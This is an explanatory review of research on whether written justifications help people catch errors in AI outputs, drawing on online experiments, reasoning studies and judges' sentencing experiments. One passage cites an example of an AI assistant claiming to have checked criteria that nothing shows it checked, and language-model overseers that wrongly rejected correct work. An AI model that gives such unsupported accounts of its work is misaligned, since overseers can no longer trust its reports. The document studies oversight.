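# Whether structured written justifications improve human reviewers' judgements of AI outputs

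## What is a structured justification, and how is a better judgement measured?

A structured justification is a short set of reasons that a reviewer writes, in answer to fixed prompts, before deciding whether to accept, correct or reject an AI system's output. Reviewers include radiologists looking at scans that software has flagged, content moderators, and clerks checking data that a model has extracted from documents. They often accept wrong outputs because fluent answers are easy to approve without checking. Having to write down reasons might slow them enough to make them check. Whether it does is an empirical question, and a higher rejection rate would not be enough to show better judgement, because reviewers might also be rejecting more correct outputs.

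In an imagined case, an AI system reads a company's annual report and returns one line: "Scope 2 emissions in 2020, 4,310 tonnes." (Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity that a company buys.) The report has 4,310 in the right table and row, but in the column for 2019. The reviewer sees the AI's line next to the table, with an "accept" button. She looks for 4,310, finds it and clicks "accept".

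Suppose the reviewer now has to fill in a form with four fields: what the source says, what counts against the output, what she checked, and her decision. To fill in the first field properly, she has to copy out the row, the column and the number, so she has a good chance of noticing the year in the column heading. The second field prompts her to look for problems, which the accept button did not. But the form may not help. She can write "table shows 4,310", "nothing", "the table" and "accept" in ten seconds, and the company's files then contain a written defence of a wrong figure. This is rationalisation, which means finding reasons for a conclusion already reached on other grounds.

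Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave nearly the same task, without the form, to 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten emissions tables from company reports, each with a figure that the instructions attributed to an AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted the errors by hand. Workers caught about 77% of the errors in which the figure came from the wrong year or scope, but 31% of those that broke a rule for what counts as a valid figure, which took some understanding of the rules to spot.

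### What the form is not

A reviewer's justification is easy to confuse with an AI explanation, the reasons an AI system gives for its own output. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of AI systems that audit other AI systems, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in which an assistant claims, in a few lines, to have reviewed the criteria, checked the candidates and selected the best match. They call such text a narrative of due diligence rather than evidence, because nothing guarantees that the assistant did the checking. A reviewer can read an AI explanation without doing any work, and she can also paste it into the form, which then holds the AI's reasons under her name.

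A justification also differs from three simpler interface features because it contains a claim, such as "Column heading: 2019", that someone else can check against the source. A rating, such as "how confident are you, from 1 to 7?", records how sure the reviewer feels but not why. A checklist records that she claims to have taken certain steps, but a tick doesn't show whether she took them. A delay, such as greying out the accept button for half a minute, records nothing.

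A delay is one kind of cognitive forcing step, a part of a procedure that interrupts quick acceptance. The literature review in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives the best-known example, making people decide for themselves before they see the AI's recommendation. A structured justification also interrupts acceptance, but it requires content as well, and experiments on delays or deciding first cannot show what that content adds. Other experiments test only process accountability, where people expect to explain how they reached a decision, whatever its result, but may not have to write anything. Much of the evidence on structured justifications comes from these related set-ups, so it matters what participants had to do in each experiment.

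### Teachers and a mark they could have counted

Working teachers, like hurried online workers, can let wrong outputs stand. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were right and wrong, and a mark of 5 out of 10. About half of the teachers, chosen at random, were told that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest were told that an AI system had. The mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were right and the work deserved 8, while in the lenient version only one was right and it deserved 2. The teachers then entered the mark they thought fair, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct one.

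In the harsh version, teachers' marks were on average 1.38 points from the true mark when the 5 came from a colleague and 1.58 points when it came from an AI, a difference of about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and county, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is the 22% increase reported in the paper's abstract. In the lenient version, the average distances were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

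The AI label had a modest effect, and only when the mark was too harsh. The error that remained under both labels is more striking. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off. On average, the teachers closed about half of that gap in the harsh version and less than half in the lenient one, although they could have worked out the right mark by counting from the list in front of them. People defer to a mark that is already on the page, whoever put it there, and they defer slightly more to a harsh mark from an AI. The reason for this extra deference is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to beliefs about the AI grader's ability, but they asked about ability only after the teachers had graded, and in both versions the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague.

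No one in this experiment wrote reasons, went through a forced-thinking step or expected to face questions, so it documents the problem but tests no remedy. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), an article about the study, quotes one of its researchers as saying that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested". Every mark in the experiment was wrong, so the data cannot distinguish teachers who recognised errors from teachers who distrusted all marks on principle.

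### Two ways to be wrong

Overreliance is accepting a wrong AI output, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of correct outputs that she rejects. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the distinction to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 separated the misuse of automation from its disuse and treated them as opposite failures.

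Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for information, which can cause overreliance. In *Meet Your New Colle(AI)gue*, Braun, Greve and colleagues (2022) had people check details that an AI had extracted from job applicants' CVs. Following earlier work by Cummings, they describe the bias as a failure to search for anything that would falsify the AI's output. The reviewer who looks for 4,310 and stops when she finds it fits that description. A reviewer can also overrely without automation bias if she searches honestly but misunderstands what she finds, as many of Beck's workers probably did with the rule-based errors.

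A good reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. This ability, called error discrimination, is separate from any general tendency to accept or reject, and researchers often fail to measure it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions, thirteen reported overreliance (accepting wrong outputs), and only eight reported underreliance (rejecting right ones). At least five studies therefore measured overreliance without separately measuring underreliance.

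### One hundred outputs

An invented example shows what that omission can hide. A reviewer checks 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Without a form, she rejects 6 of the wrong outputs and 4 of the right ones. With the form, she rejects 10 of the wrong outputs and 12 of the right ones.

| | Without the form | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 6 | 10 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 80) | 4 | 12 |
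| Overreliance | 70% | 50% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 15% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 82 | 78 |

If a study reported only overreliance, the fall from 70% to 50% would look like a success, even though the reviewer now makes 78 correct decisions instead of 82. That is worse than having no reviewer, since accepting every output unread would have been correct 80 times.

Accuracy alone can also mislead, because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. The form kept reviewers from accepting 4 wrong outputs but led them to reject 8 right ones. If accepting a wrong output does more than twice the damage of rejecting a right one, as it would in many settings, the form did more good than harm. But a manager might get much the same result without a form by telling reviewers to reject when in doubt. To know whether the form did anything more, we need to measure how well reviewers tell right outputs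 from wrong ones separately from how readily they reject.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, offers a way to measure reviewers' judgement. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI. Suppose each output gives the reviewer an impression of wrongness, and she rejects the output if that impression is stronger than some threshold. Wrong outputs give stronger impressions on average, but the distributions for right and wrong outputs overlap. Her sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, and her response bias is where she sets the threshold.

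For a reviewer of AI outputs, a hit is a wrong output that she rejects and a false alarm is a right output that she rejects. Sensitivity, written d′, is then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Without the form the hit rate is 6/20, or 0.30, and the false-alarm rate is 4/80, or 0.05. That gives −0.52 + 1.64, or about 1.12. With the form the rates are 0.50 and 0.15, and d′ is 0 + 1.04, or about 1.04. With only 20 wrong outputs a difference that small means nothing, so the fair reading is that her discernment has not improved. The line has moved, though. Its usual measure is the criterion, c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], and it drops from about 1.08 to 0.52, which means that she now needs much less evidence of a fault before she rejects. She has become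 more suspicious and no more discerning. Had the form raised her hits to 10 while her false alarms stayed at 4, d′ would have risen to about 1.64 and her correct decisions to 86.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed reliably between the groups, but the criterion did. People who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present, and those who also got an explanation shifted furthest. People who could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation kept roughly the same criterion as people with no AI. A hit here meant finding a real theme, so the shift was towards saying yes, whatever the AI had advised. Nobody wrote a structured justification in this study either, as it compared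 ways of presenting AI help.

Overseers can also become too suspicious, at least when they are language models. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, longer accounts of checking left these overseers' detection of errors close to perfect, but the share of correct work that one model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. This isn't direct evidence about people, but it shows that the false-alarm rate can rise sharply while the hit rate barely changes.

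The four counts don't show whether a reviewer relied on the AI. If she would have made the same mistake on her own, her acceptance of the wrong output is not evidence that she depended on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore treats reliance as undefined when a person's first judgement already agrees with the advice. Experimenters who want to measure reliance collect an unaided answer first, but this is itself a cognitive forcing step and may change the behaviour they want to observe.

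Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, go further and object to the usual definition of overreliance, which is accepting wrong advice. They point to experiments in which people with AI help did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed it too little. Yet most of their lost points came from accepting its mistakes, so by the usual definition they followed it too much. The invented reviewer with the form shows a milder version of this conflict. She would score higher by accepting everything, but 10 of her 22 mistakes are wrong outputs she accepted.

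Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees both the person's own answer and the AI's and always picks the one more likely to be right. They then work out how well this ideal would do if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. The points lost to this restriction come from following the AI too often or too rarely, and any further points the person loses come from following it on the wrong occasions. They used this method to reanalyse an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI too often but lost little by it, and most of their loss came from failing to distinguish when to follow it. If that holds elsewhere, a form that only makes reviewers accept AI answers less often addresses the smaller part of the problem.

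### From the prompt to the correction

The case for structured justifications rests on a causal chain. The prompt makes the reviewer deliberate, which leads her to check the output against something outside it. Checking lets her detect the error, and she then corrects it. If each step happens, hits rise faster than false alarms and d′ goes up. But if the form only makes reviewers wary, they reject more correct outputs as well as more incorrect ones.

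Each step in this chain can fail. The prompt may lead the reviewer to rationalise instead of deliberate. Dual-process theories, which distinguish fast, effortless Type 1 thinking from slow, effortful Type 2 thinking, give a reason to hope that the prompt will help, but people can use slow thinking to defend a conclusion as easily as to test it. The reviewer may also deliberate without checking, by thinking about the AI's line without opening the report. Spending more time is weak evidence of more checking. In Beck and colleagues' regressions, workers who took longer missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures, and the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Finally, checking may not reveal the error, as must have happened with many workers who approved figures that broke the reporting rules shown on their screen.

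The last step, from detecting an error to correcting it, is hard to observe in most experiments. The Greek teachers who left a harsh mark low may not have counted the right answers, or they may have counted them and deferred anyway. A form would help the first group more than the second. Beck and colleagues varied the effort that correction took. Half of their workers had to type in the right figure whenever they called the AI's figure incorrect, while calling it correct took one click. Those workers rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% in the other group, but the difference disappeared in the regression model. The extra work had made them more inclined to accept the AI's figures. Requiring a justification only for rejections would probably have the same effect, which is why reviewers in the opening case fill in the form before either decision.

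## Why might writing reasons change a judgement?

The expectation that a prompt will make a reviewer deliberate comes from dual-process theory. *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* traces the idea of two kinds of thinking back at least to antiquity, and its prominence in research on human thinking to the 1960s. Many people know the two kinds as System 1 and System 2. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) dropped those names for Type 1 and Type 2, because the older names suggest that exactly two systems in the brain are responsible for them.

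Evans and Stanovich define Type 1 and Type 2 thinking more narrowly than popular accounts do. Type 1 thinking is autonomous, meaning it runs whenever its trigger appears, and it makes little demand on working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information. Recognising a familiar face is an example. Type 2 thinking needs working memory and lets people reason about a supposition while keeping it separate from what they believe. A reviewer does this when she wonders what she would see in the table if the AI's figure were wrong. Speed, consciousness and correctness often go along with one type or the other, but they are not part of either definition.

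On their account, Type 1 thinking supplies a default answer, which Type 2 thinking may override. Working memory is limited, so people usually keep the default and override it only when difficulty, novelty and motivation combine to make the effort worthwhile. A reviewer checking the eightieth emissions figure of the afternoon is unlikely to make that effort. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the theory to people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. They argue that routine decisions keep people in Type 1 thinking, that people don't easily leave it partway through a task, and that developers should therefore add friction at chosen points. This is a position paper, and it does not test written reasons.

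### The bat and the ball

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, introduced the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that measure whether people override a tempting first answer. In the first question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 by itself, and the two together would cost $1.20. If b is the price of the ball in dollars,

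b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10,

so 2b = 0.10 and the ball costs 5 cents.

Frederick collected answers from 3,428 people, most of them students at American universities. Only 17% answered all three questions correctly, and 33% got none right. Those who answered 10 cents thought the question was easier than those who answered 5 cents did. They estimated that 92% of others would solve it, while those who answered 5 cents estimated 62%, presumably because they had first thought of 10 cents themselves. In the margins, Frederick often found 10 cents crossed out next to 5 cents, but never the reverse. People did much better on a question with the same structure, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is no easier, but the numbers lead people to calculate.

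In the bat-and-ball problem, nearly everyone who rejects the intuitive answer of 10 cents finds the correct answer of 5 cents, so almost all the difficulty is in noticing the error. Making people write out their working seems a good way to prevent this kind of mistake. It seems less likely to help reviewers catch a figure that breaks a reporting rule, because a reviewer who doesn't understand the rule won't learn it by stopping to think.

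Experiments on belief bias come closer to a reviewer's job, since participants judge an argument that someone else has written. In one example, the premises were that nothing addictive is inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. Does it follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes? It doesn't, because the premises leave open that every addictive thing is a cigarette. But the conclusion is plainly true in the real world, and 71% of participants accepted the argument. When the same faulty argument led to the conclusion that some millionaires are not rich, only 10% accepted it. Evans and Stanovich give these acceptance rates, which combine three experiments from 1983:

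| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows from the premises | 89% | 56% |
| Conclusion does not follow | 71% | 10% |

Participants were much better at telling good arguments from bad ones when they disbelieved the conclusion. The acceptance rates for good and bad arguments differed by 46 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable and by 18 when it was believable. Psychologists have long disagreed about why. Most AI outputs that reach a reviewer are plausible, so reviewers usually work under the condition in which these participants did worse.

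Evans and Stanovich cite further experiments in which time pressure, or a second task that occupied working memory, made participants rely more on belief and less on logic. The errors leaned towards belief, whereas merely making the problems harder would be expected to produce more random errors. This is some of the better evidence that a separate, effortful process normally limits belief bias.

Type 1 thinking is sometimes a good guide. Evans and Stanovich distinguish benign environments, where practice has taught people useful cues, from hostile ones, where the cues are misleading or others, such as advertisers, have arranged them for their own advantage. Fluent AI text can be a hostile environment in this sense, even if nobody intends it. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

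### First answers that are already right

Two sets of findings make it doubtful that people usually start with a wrong intuition and correct it by thinking longer. If they did, a form that only slowed them down would help somewhat.

Thompson and colleagues (2011), cited by Evans and Stanovich, found that people who felt sure of their first answer spent less time rethinking it and were less likely to change it. This happens even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. A greyed-out accept button gives a reviewer time to reconsider, but if the output feels right, she has no reason to use that time.

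Second, many first answers need no correction. In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) used a two-response method, in which participants answer a reasoning problem immediately and then take extra time before giving a final answer. Four experiments used techniques such as tight deadlines and a competing mental task to prevent deliberation before the first answer. Participants often gave the logically correct answer first, quickly and confidently, even though the problem also suggested a tempting wrong one. Bago and De Neys sketched a revised theory in which a problem triggers several intuitions of different strengths, and performance depends on which is strongest.

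Under the revised theory, a delay helps less. Reviewers whose first impression is right gain nothing from waiting, and some may abandon it. The others need something to weaken their first impression or strengthen a rival one, such as another look at the column heading. Other experiments support this caution: contrary to the findings on time pressure, showing people a problem for less time hasn't always increased belief bias, and giving them more time has sometimes made them more likely to draw the conclusion they already believed.

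Some critics reject the division into two types. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, whose 2011 critique Evans and Stanovich discuss, pointed out that theorists describe the types by long lists of paired features, such as fast and slow or unconscious and conscious. Six such pairs allow 64 combinations, but only two would occur if the features always came together. Evans and Stanovich reply that no specific theory requires all the features to come together, and that one defining difference is enough to separate the types. They agree that the other features can occur in different combinations, which is another reason not to treat the time a reviewer spends on an output as a measure of deliberation.

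Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also argued that a single kind of rule-based process could explain both fast and slow judgements. *Only One?* (2013), a published commentary on the paper by Evans and Stanovich, similarly objects that the model Evans and Stanovich end up defending looks much like the single-process model they oppose. This dispute makes little difference to a reviewer's form, since even Evans and Stanovich hold that Type 2 thinking can range from careful to casual. On either view, a reviewer can fill in every field with very little thought, so the form's value depends on whether it gets her to do something she would otherwise have skipped.

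### Writing reasons compared with waiting

An online experiment published in 2020 tested this most directly, because it compared written reasons with a delay. The researchers randomly assigned 1,748 UK adults to seven groups. Everyone took a newer version of Frederick's test, which has four questions that depend less on arithmetic. In one, participants had to say which place a runner is in after she overtakes the person in second place. The right answer is second, though first is tempting.

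Participants in the justification group had to explain their reasoning in at least one sentence, in a box on the same screen as the answer. The delay group saw a timer and an instruction to think for at least 20 seconds before answering. The memory group first wrote about a time when careful reasoning had helped them, a common way to prompt reflection. The training group worked through three other trick questions, then received the right answers and explanations of the biases involved. A fifth group did both the training and the justification task. One of the two control groups went straight to the test, and the other first wrote four sentences describing an object, to account for any effect of writing itself.

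Written justification raised scores by 0.47 standard deviations over the group that went straight to the test and by 0.40 over the group that had described an object. Training raised scores by about as much, and adding justification to the training brought no clear further gain. The delay and the memory task made no detectable difference. However, about 45% of the delay group answered at least one question before the 20 seconds were up, so this was not a fair test of the delay.

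Members of the same team dealt with that problem in a larger experiment, published in 2023. It had 3,667 participants and used a different five-question test that included the bat-and-ball question. This time the delay groups could not submit an answer until 10 or 20 seconds had passed. The table gives each effect size in standard deviations, compared with the group that went straight to the test in the 2020 experiment and with both control groups combined in the 2023 experiment.

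| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Written justification | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Delay | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.01 and 0.02 (not significant) |
| Memory of careful reasoning | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Training with explanations | 0.52 | 0.58 |

Justification still helped in the second experiment, but the benefit was less than half as large. The justification group averaged about 2.5 correct answers out of five, against 2.2 for the controls, and when the researchers compared it with each of the two control groups separately, only one difference was significant. The benefit of training held up much better. The delay again failed to help, even though nobody could skip it. The two tests used different questions, which may explain some of the drop, and no independent team was involved, so 0.19 is probably the safer estimate of the effect of a one-sentence explanation.

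The 2023 experiment also included a group whose instructions praised reason and told them to rely on it. These participants reported reasoning more than the controls did but scored no better. A form that tells reviewers to consider the output carefully could likewise make them feel diligent without helping them catch more errors.

Unlike most research on AI oversight, both experiments tested written reasons, but they differ from a reviewer's work in two ways. Participants explained their own answers, whereas a reviewer judges an AI's answer. The tempting answer was also always wrong, as with the marks shown to the Greek teachers, so participants would have done better just by distrusting their first thought. The experiments therefore can't show whether writing reasons helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or only makes them more suspicious.

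### Three ways in which writing could help

The simplest explanation of the benefit is that writing takes time, but extra seconds alone seem to help very little in ordinary checking. In the 2020 experiment, the groups that wrote justifications took longer over the test than all the others, and people who spent more time scored slightly higher. But participants who had only the training scored as well as the justification group and answered faster, and the forced delays tested in 2023 had no benefit. Longer waits might do more, especially where the first reaction is emotional and needs time to fade.

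Writing reasons may also prompt people to look for evidence against their first answer. Research on conditional reasoning gives some support for this, although its participants didn't write down reasons. For example, if a car slows down whenever someone presses the brake, it doesn't follow that someone pressed the brake whenever the car slows down. A steep hill could also slow it, which makes the hill a counterexample. Evans and Stanovich report that people with more working memory are better at thinking of counterexamples. When told to reason logically, these people used counterexamples to reject faulty inferences but not valid ones. A good review form should similarly help reviewers catch more errors without raising more false alarms.

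In another experiment that Evans and Stanovich describe, people of higher cognitive ability overcame their belief bias only when the researchers specifically told them to reason logically and to draw only conclusions that had to follow. Their ability alone didn't make them look for flaws. A field headed "what counts against this output?" gives reviewers a similarly specific instruction, unlike one headed "explain your decision". But a reviewer who has to write something against a correct output may talk herself into rejecting it.

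The third possibility is that writing exposes a gap in what the writer knows or has checked. Someone who believes that the ball costs 10 cents can write "ball 10 cents, bat $1.10, total $1.20" and see at once that the total is wrong. But she can also write "$1.10 minus $1.00 leaves 10 cents", which is a fluent explanation of the wrong answer. Either would satisfy a request to explain her reasoning, but only the first includes a check, and she is much more likely to write it if she has to give both prices and their total on the form.

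Similarly, the emissions reviewer learns more from copying out the column heading than from writing that the number is in the table. In both online experiments the researchers left the content of the explanation open, so the results don't show how much more a prompt for a particular check would achieve, and may understate the value of a well-designed form. If the form requires a reviewer to state the relevant reporting rule, she might also realise that she doesn't know it, provided she doesn't invent one.

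### Reasons for a choice already made

On a less hopeful account, written reasons mostly rationalise a judgement the reviewer has already made. Evans and Stanovich call it a persistent fallacy that Type 2 (deliberate) thinking necessarily leads to correct answers.

Their clearest example of rationalisation is the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, D, 3 and 7. The participant has to turn over only the cards needed to test the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is A and 7, because a 7 with an A behind it would break the rule. Turning over the 3 is useless, since the rule doesn't say what must be behind a 3. Only about 10% of people get this right. Most choose the A alone or the A and the 3. Psychologists call this tendency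 to choose the cards that the rule mentions "matching bias".

When asked why, people who choose the matching cards justify their choice by appealing to the logic of the task. Evans and Stanovich write that they know of no case in which a participant gave matching, or any other established bias, as the reason for a wrong answer. Most people who answer correctly can explain the reasoning that led them there. A supervisor therefore learns little from the fact that an explanation sounds logical, since people can give one for both right and wrong answers.

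The reviewer who searches the table for 4,310 and stops when she finds it does something similar to choosing the 3. Correctly writing down that the number is in the table may then make her feel that she has checked.

The 2023 experiment included a small test of giving reasons after an initial answer. Two further groups first answered each question under a five-second limit, which most participants overran. They then saw their answer again and had to wait ten seconds before confirming or changing it. One group also had to explain its reasoning at that point. Both groups improved by about half a question out of five, and the group that wrote explanations improved no more than the other. Neither scored higher than the controls, who had answered once with no special instructions.

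Rationalisation would produce this result, because people who already have an answer can simply write a defence of it. But participants may instead have used the second look to correct errors caused by the time limit, which left them little else to correct. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed an effect as small as the one justification had elsewhere in the same study. The result gives some reason, though not a conclusive one, to worry about forms that reviewers fill in after they have made up their minds.

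Outside puzzles of this kind, studies of written justification have had mixed results. Several experiments in the 1990s found that it reduces framing effects, in which people choose differently between the same options depending on whether the wording emphasises gains or losses. Later experiments found similar benefits in medical and consumer choices. Others found no effect, and some, going back to 1991, found that giving reasons made decisions worse. The risk of worse decisions appears to be greatest where people want a particular conclusion to be true. Even a reviewer with no stake in an emissions figure has a reason to accept it, because accepting an output is usually the quickest way to finish the batch.

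### What each account predicts

The two accounts differ most sharply over convincing errors, which a reviewer would miss at a glance but could catch with a simple check. If writing makes people deliberate, a form should help most with these errors, because the reviewer's first impression is wrong but easy to correct. If writing mostly leads people to rationalise, a form should help least with them, because a strong first impression is the easiest to defend. It should then help only with slips that any pause would have caught.

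The 2023 experiment provides weak evidence. For the three questions from Frederick's test, the researchers separated tempting wrong answers from wrong answers that few people find attractive. Justification was the only technique that significantly reduced the unattractive errors. Tempting errors, which the researchers counted over all five questions, also fell, but not significantly. The two effects were almost the same size (0.18 and 0.14 standard deviations), so the data don't show that justification works better on one kind of error than on the other.

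If writing reasons makes reviewers deliberate, they should accept about as many correct outputs as before and reject more of the wrong ones, which would improve their ability to tell the two apart (d′). If reviewers only rationalise decisions they have already made, their decisions should be nearly the same with or without the form. Neither account would explain well why reviewers rejected more correct and wrong outputs alike.

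The two accounts also have different implications for what the form should ask and when reviewers should see it. If the deliberation account is right, an open question such as "why do you accept this?" should be enough, even for a reviewer who is already leaning towards an answer. If the rationalisation account is right, that reviewer will respond to the question by giving reasons for the answer she already favours. To change her decision, the form would have to reach her before she settles on an answer, or direct her to something that could prove her wrong, such as the heading of the column in which she found the number.

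## Does writing reasons improve the decisions of judges, officials and doctors?

Studies that use puzzles with a tempting wrong answer don't show whether writing reasons would help trained people make real decisions. Judges are a good test, because many courts require them to give written reasons. American judges have long talked about the decision that "won't write", in which a judge tries to justify the verdict she has in mind, finds that the argument fails once she writes it down, and changes the verdict.

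Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested this idea on serving judges in China. Dislike of a defendant had less effect on judges who wrote their reasons before deciding than on judges who went straight to the decision. A forced period of deliberation reduced the bias about as much, while delegating the reasons to someone else increased it. An early version of the research appears in Liu's doctoral dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016). The figures that follow come from the dissertation and may differ slightly from the published ones.

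### A robbed driver and a bribe

The participants were 145 judges from Zhejiang province who were attending short training courses. They read about a woman whom three men robbed as she drove out of her garage. She chased their motorcycle in her car and knocked it down, and one of the men died. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in self-defence or had gone too far, which would make her guilty of manslaughter, and then give a sentence. About half also read that the stolen money was a bribe the woman, a government official, had solicited that day. A separate trial would deal with the bribery. The bribe has no bearing on self-defence, so any extra punishment from the judges who knew about it measures bias.

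Liu also varied what the judges did before deciding. One group decided directly. A second group first had to write down legal and factual reasons that might justify each of the two verdicts. A third group had to spend at least a minute on a page that showed the case again and suggested that they reread it and think. The table gives the average sentence in years.

| | Knew about the bribe | Did not know | Gap |
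|---|---|---|---|
| Decided directly | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.3 |
| Waited a minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.3 |

Among judges who decided directly, knowing about the bribe added about 1.3 years, far more than chance would explain. In the writing and waiting groups, it added about a third of a year, which could easily be chance. Testing whether writing or waiting helped requires comparing these gaps directly, because a significant gap in one group and a non-significant gap in another don't prove that the gaps differ. Writing narrowed the gap by 0.96 years (standard error 0.53) and waiting narrowed it by 0.97 years (standard error 0.59), but neither reduction is significant at the usual 5% level. Each of the six groups had only 20 to 27 judges, so the experiment could detect only very large effects.

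Few of these judges would have asked for help. When Liu asked whether feelings about litigants influenced their decisions in practice, 73% of those who answered said "never" or "only in extreme circumstances".

### Was it the writing or the wait?

If a minute's wait does as much as writing reasons, judges may only need time to think. The other measurements are consistent with this. Judges who wrote reasons took 322 seconds on average to decide, those who waited took 284, and those who decided directly took 206. Both slower groups were also less confident in their decisions, at 64% and 66% compared with 72%. Liu takes this to mean that both procedures made judges question their first reaction. The writers were also prompted to consider both verdicts, unlike the waiting group, but this brought no visible extra benefit in sentencing.

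The results for verdicts were slightly different. Among judges who decided directly, 71% of those who knew about the bribe convicted the driver, compared with 56% of those who didn't. After writing, the figures were 57% and 60%, so the gap had gone. After waiting, they were 62% and 48%, which is almost the original gap. None of these differences is statistically significant, but an experiment this small can't show that writing and waiting work equally well. Writing could be a good deal better than waiting, or somewhat worse.

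The wait seems to have had a larger effect here than the shorter delays in the online puzzle experiments. These judges had the case in front of them and were told to reread it, and anger at a corrupt official may fade in a minute. The reviewer checking an emissions figure has no such feelings, so a wait is less likely to help her.

Two smaller experiments in Liu's dissertation tested other ways of making judges more careful. In one, with 77 judges, some first had to answer a hard question about a legal definition that was irrelevant to the case. Of these, 68% then gave the decision that Liu had classed as less impulsive, compared with 46% of the others, a difference just short of significance. The question did not require judges to give reasons about the case, so if the effect is real, part of the benefit of writing may come from putting judges in a legal frame of mind, whatever they write.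 The other experiment tested only the expectation of scrutiny. Some judges learned that law students would discuss their decisions anonymously, and this made no detectable difference.

In the published article, Liu also studied delegation, modelled on judges who leave the drafting of an opinion to their law clerks, and found that it reinforced bias. This is one reason to think that the writing itself matters. A likely explanation is that a judge who expects someone else to find the arguments never has to discover that she can't write a convincing one herself. A reviewer who lets an AI draft her justification is in much the same position.

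### Ignoring the wrong facts and keeping the right ones

A smaller gap between the two groups of judges doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Writing might have made the judges more cautious about everything, including facts that ought to count against a defendant. Similarly, a reviewer might become more suspicious of AI outputs without getting better at telling which are wrong.

Liu checked this by giving the same judges a second case. A restaurant worker whose wages were three months late stole 23,172 yuan from people he worked with. Some judges read that he had recently served ten months in prison for theft. Chinese law treats a repeat offence as grounds for a longer sentence, so these judges should give longer sentences than the others, and a good procedure should preserve that difference. Judges who decided directly added 1.05 years for the previous conviction. Those who wrote reasons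 first added 1.0 years, and those who waited added 0.85.

So writing reduced the influence of the fact that judges should have ignored and left the influence of the other fact almost unchanged. This is the legal counterpart of better error discrimination, and the most encouraging result in the dissertation for anyone designing a review form. But the result is imprecise. The estimated change in the gap after writing was 0.04 years, with a standard error of 0.50, so writing could have cut the gap by almost a year or widened it by as much. The prompt also differed, asking only why the chosen sentence was appropriate. Only 36 judges gave a sentence after writing, compared with 49 who decided directly and 46 who waited, which suggests that some judges gave up when they reached the text box.

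### Before or after the verdict

An earlier experiment in the same dissertation tested timing. The 81 judges were taking a course in academic writing, so they may have been unusually comfortable giving written reasons. They considered a case in which a poor man, rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle, hit a pedestrian, who spent 56 days in hospital and lost a large income. The law required the rider to compensate the pedestrian in full, but judges who sympathised with him might have wanted to award less.

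All of the judges had to write reasons. One group wrote them before deciding and the other group afterwards, with each step on a separate page. Of those who wrote first, 65% ordered full compensation, compared with 32% of those who decided first. The average award was about 183,000 yuan among those who wrote first and 138,000 among those who decided first. If the order had no effect, a difference in verdicts this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand, so this is much firmer evidence than the robbery case.

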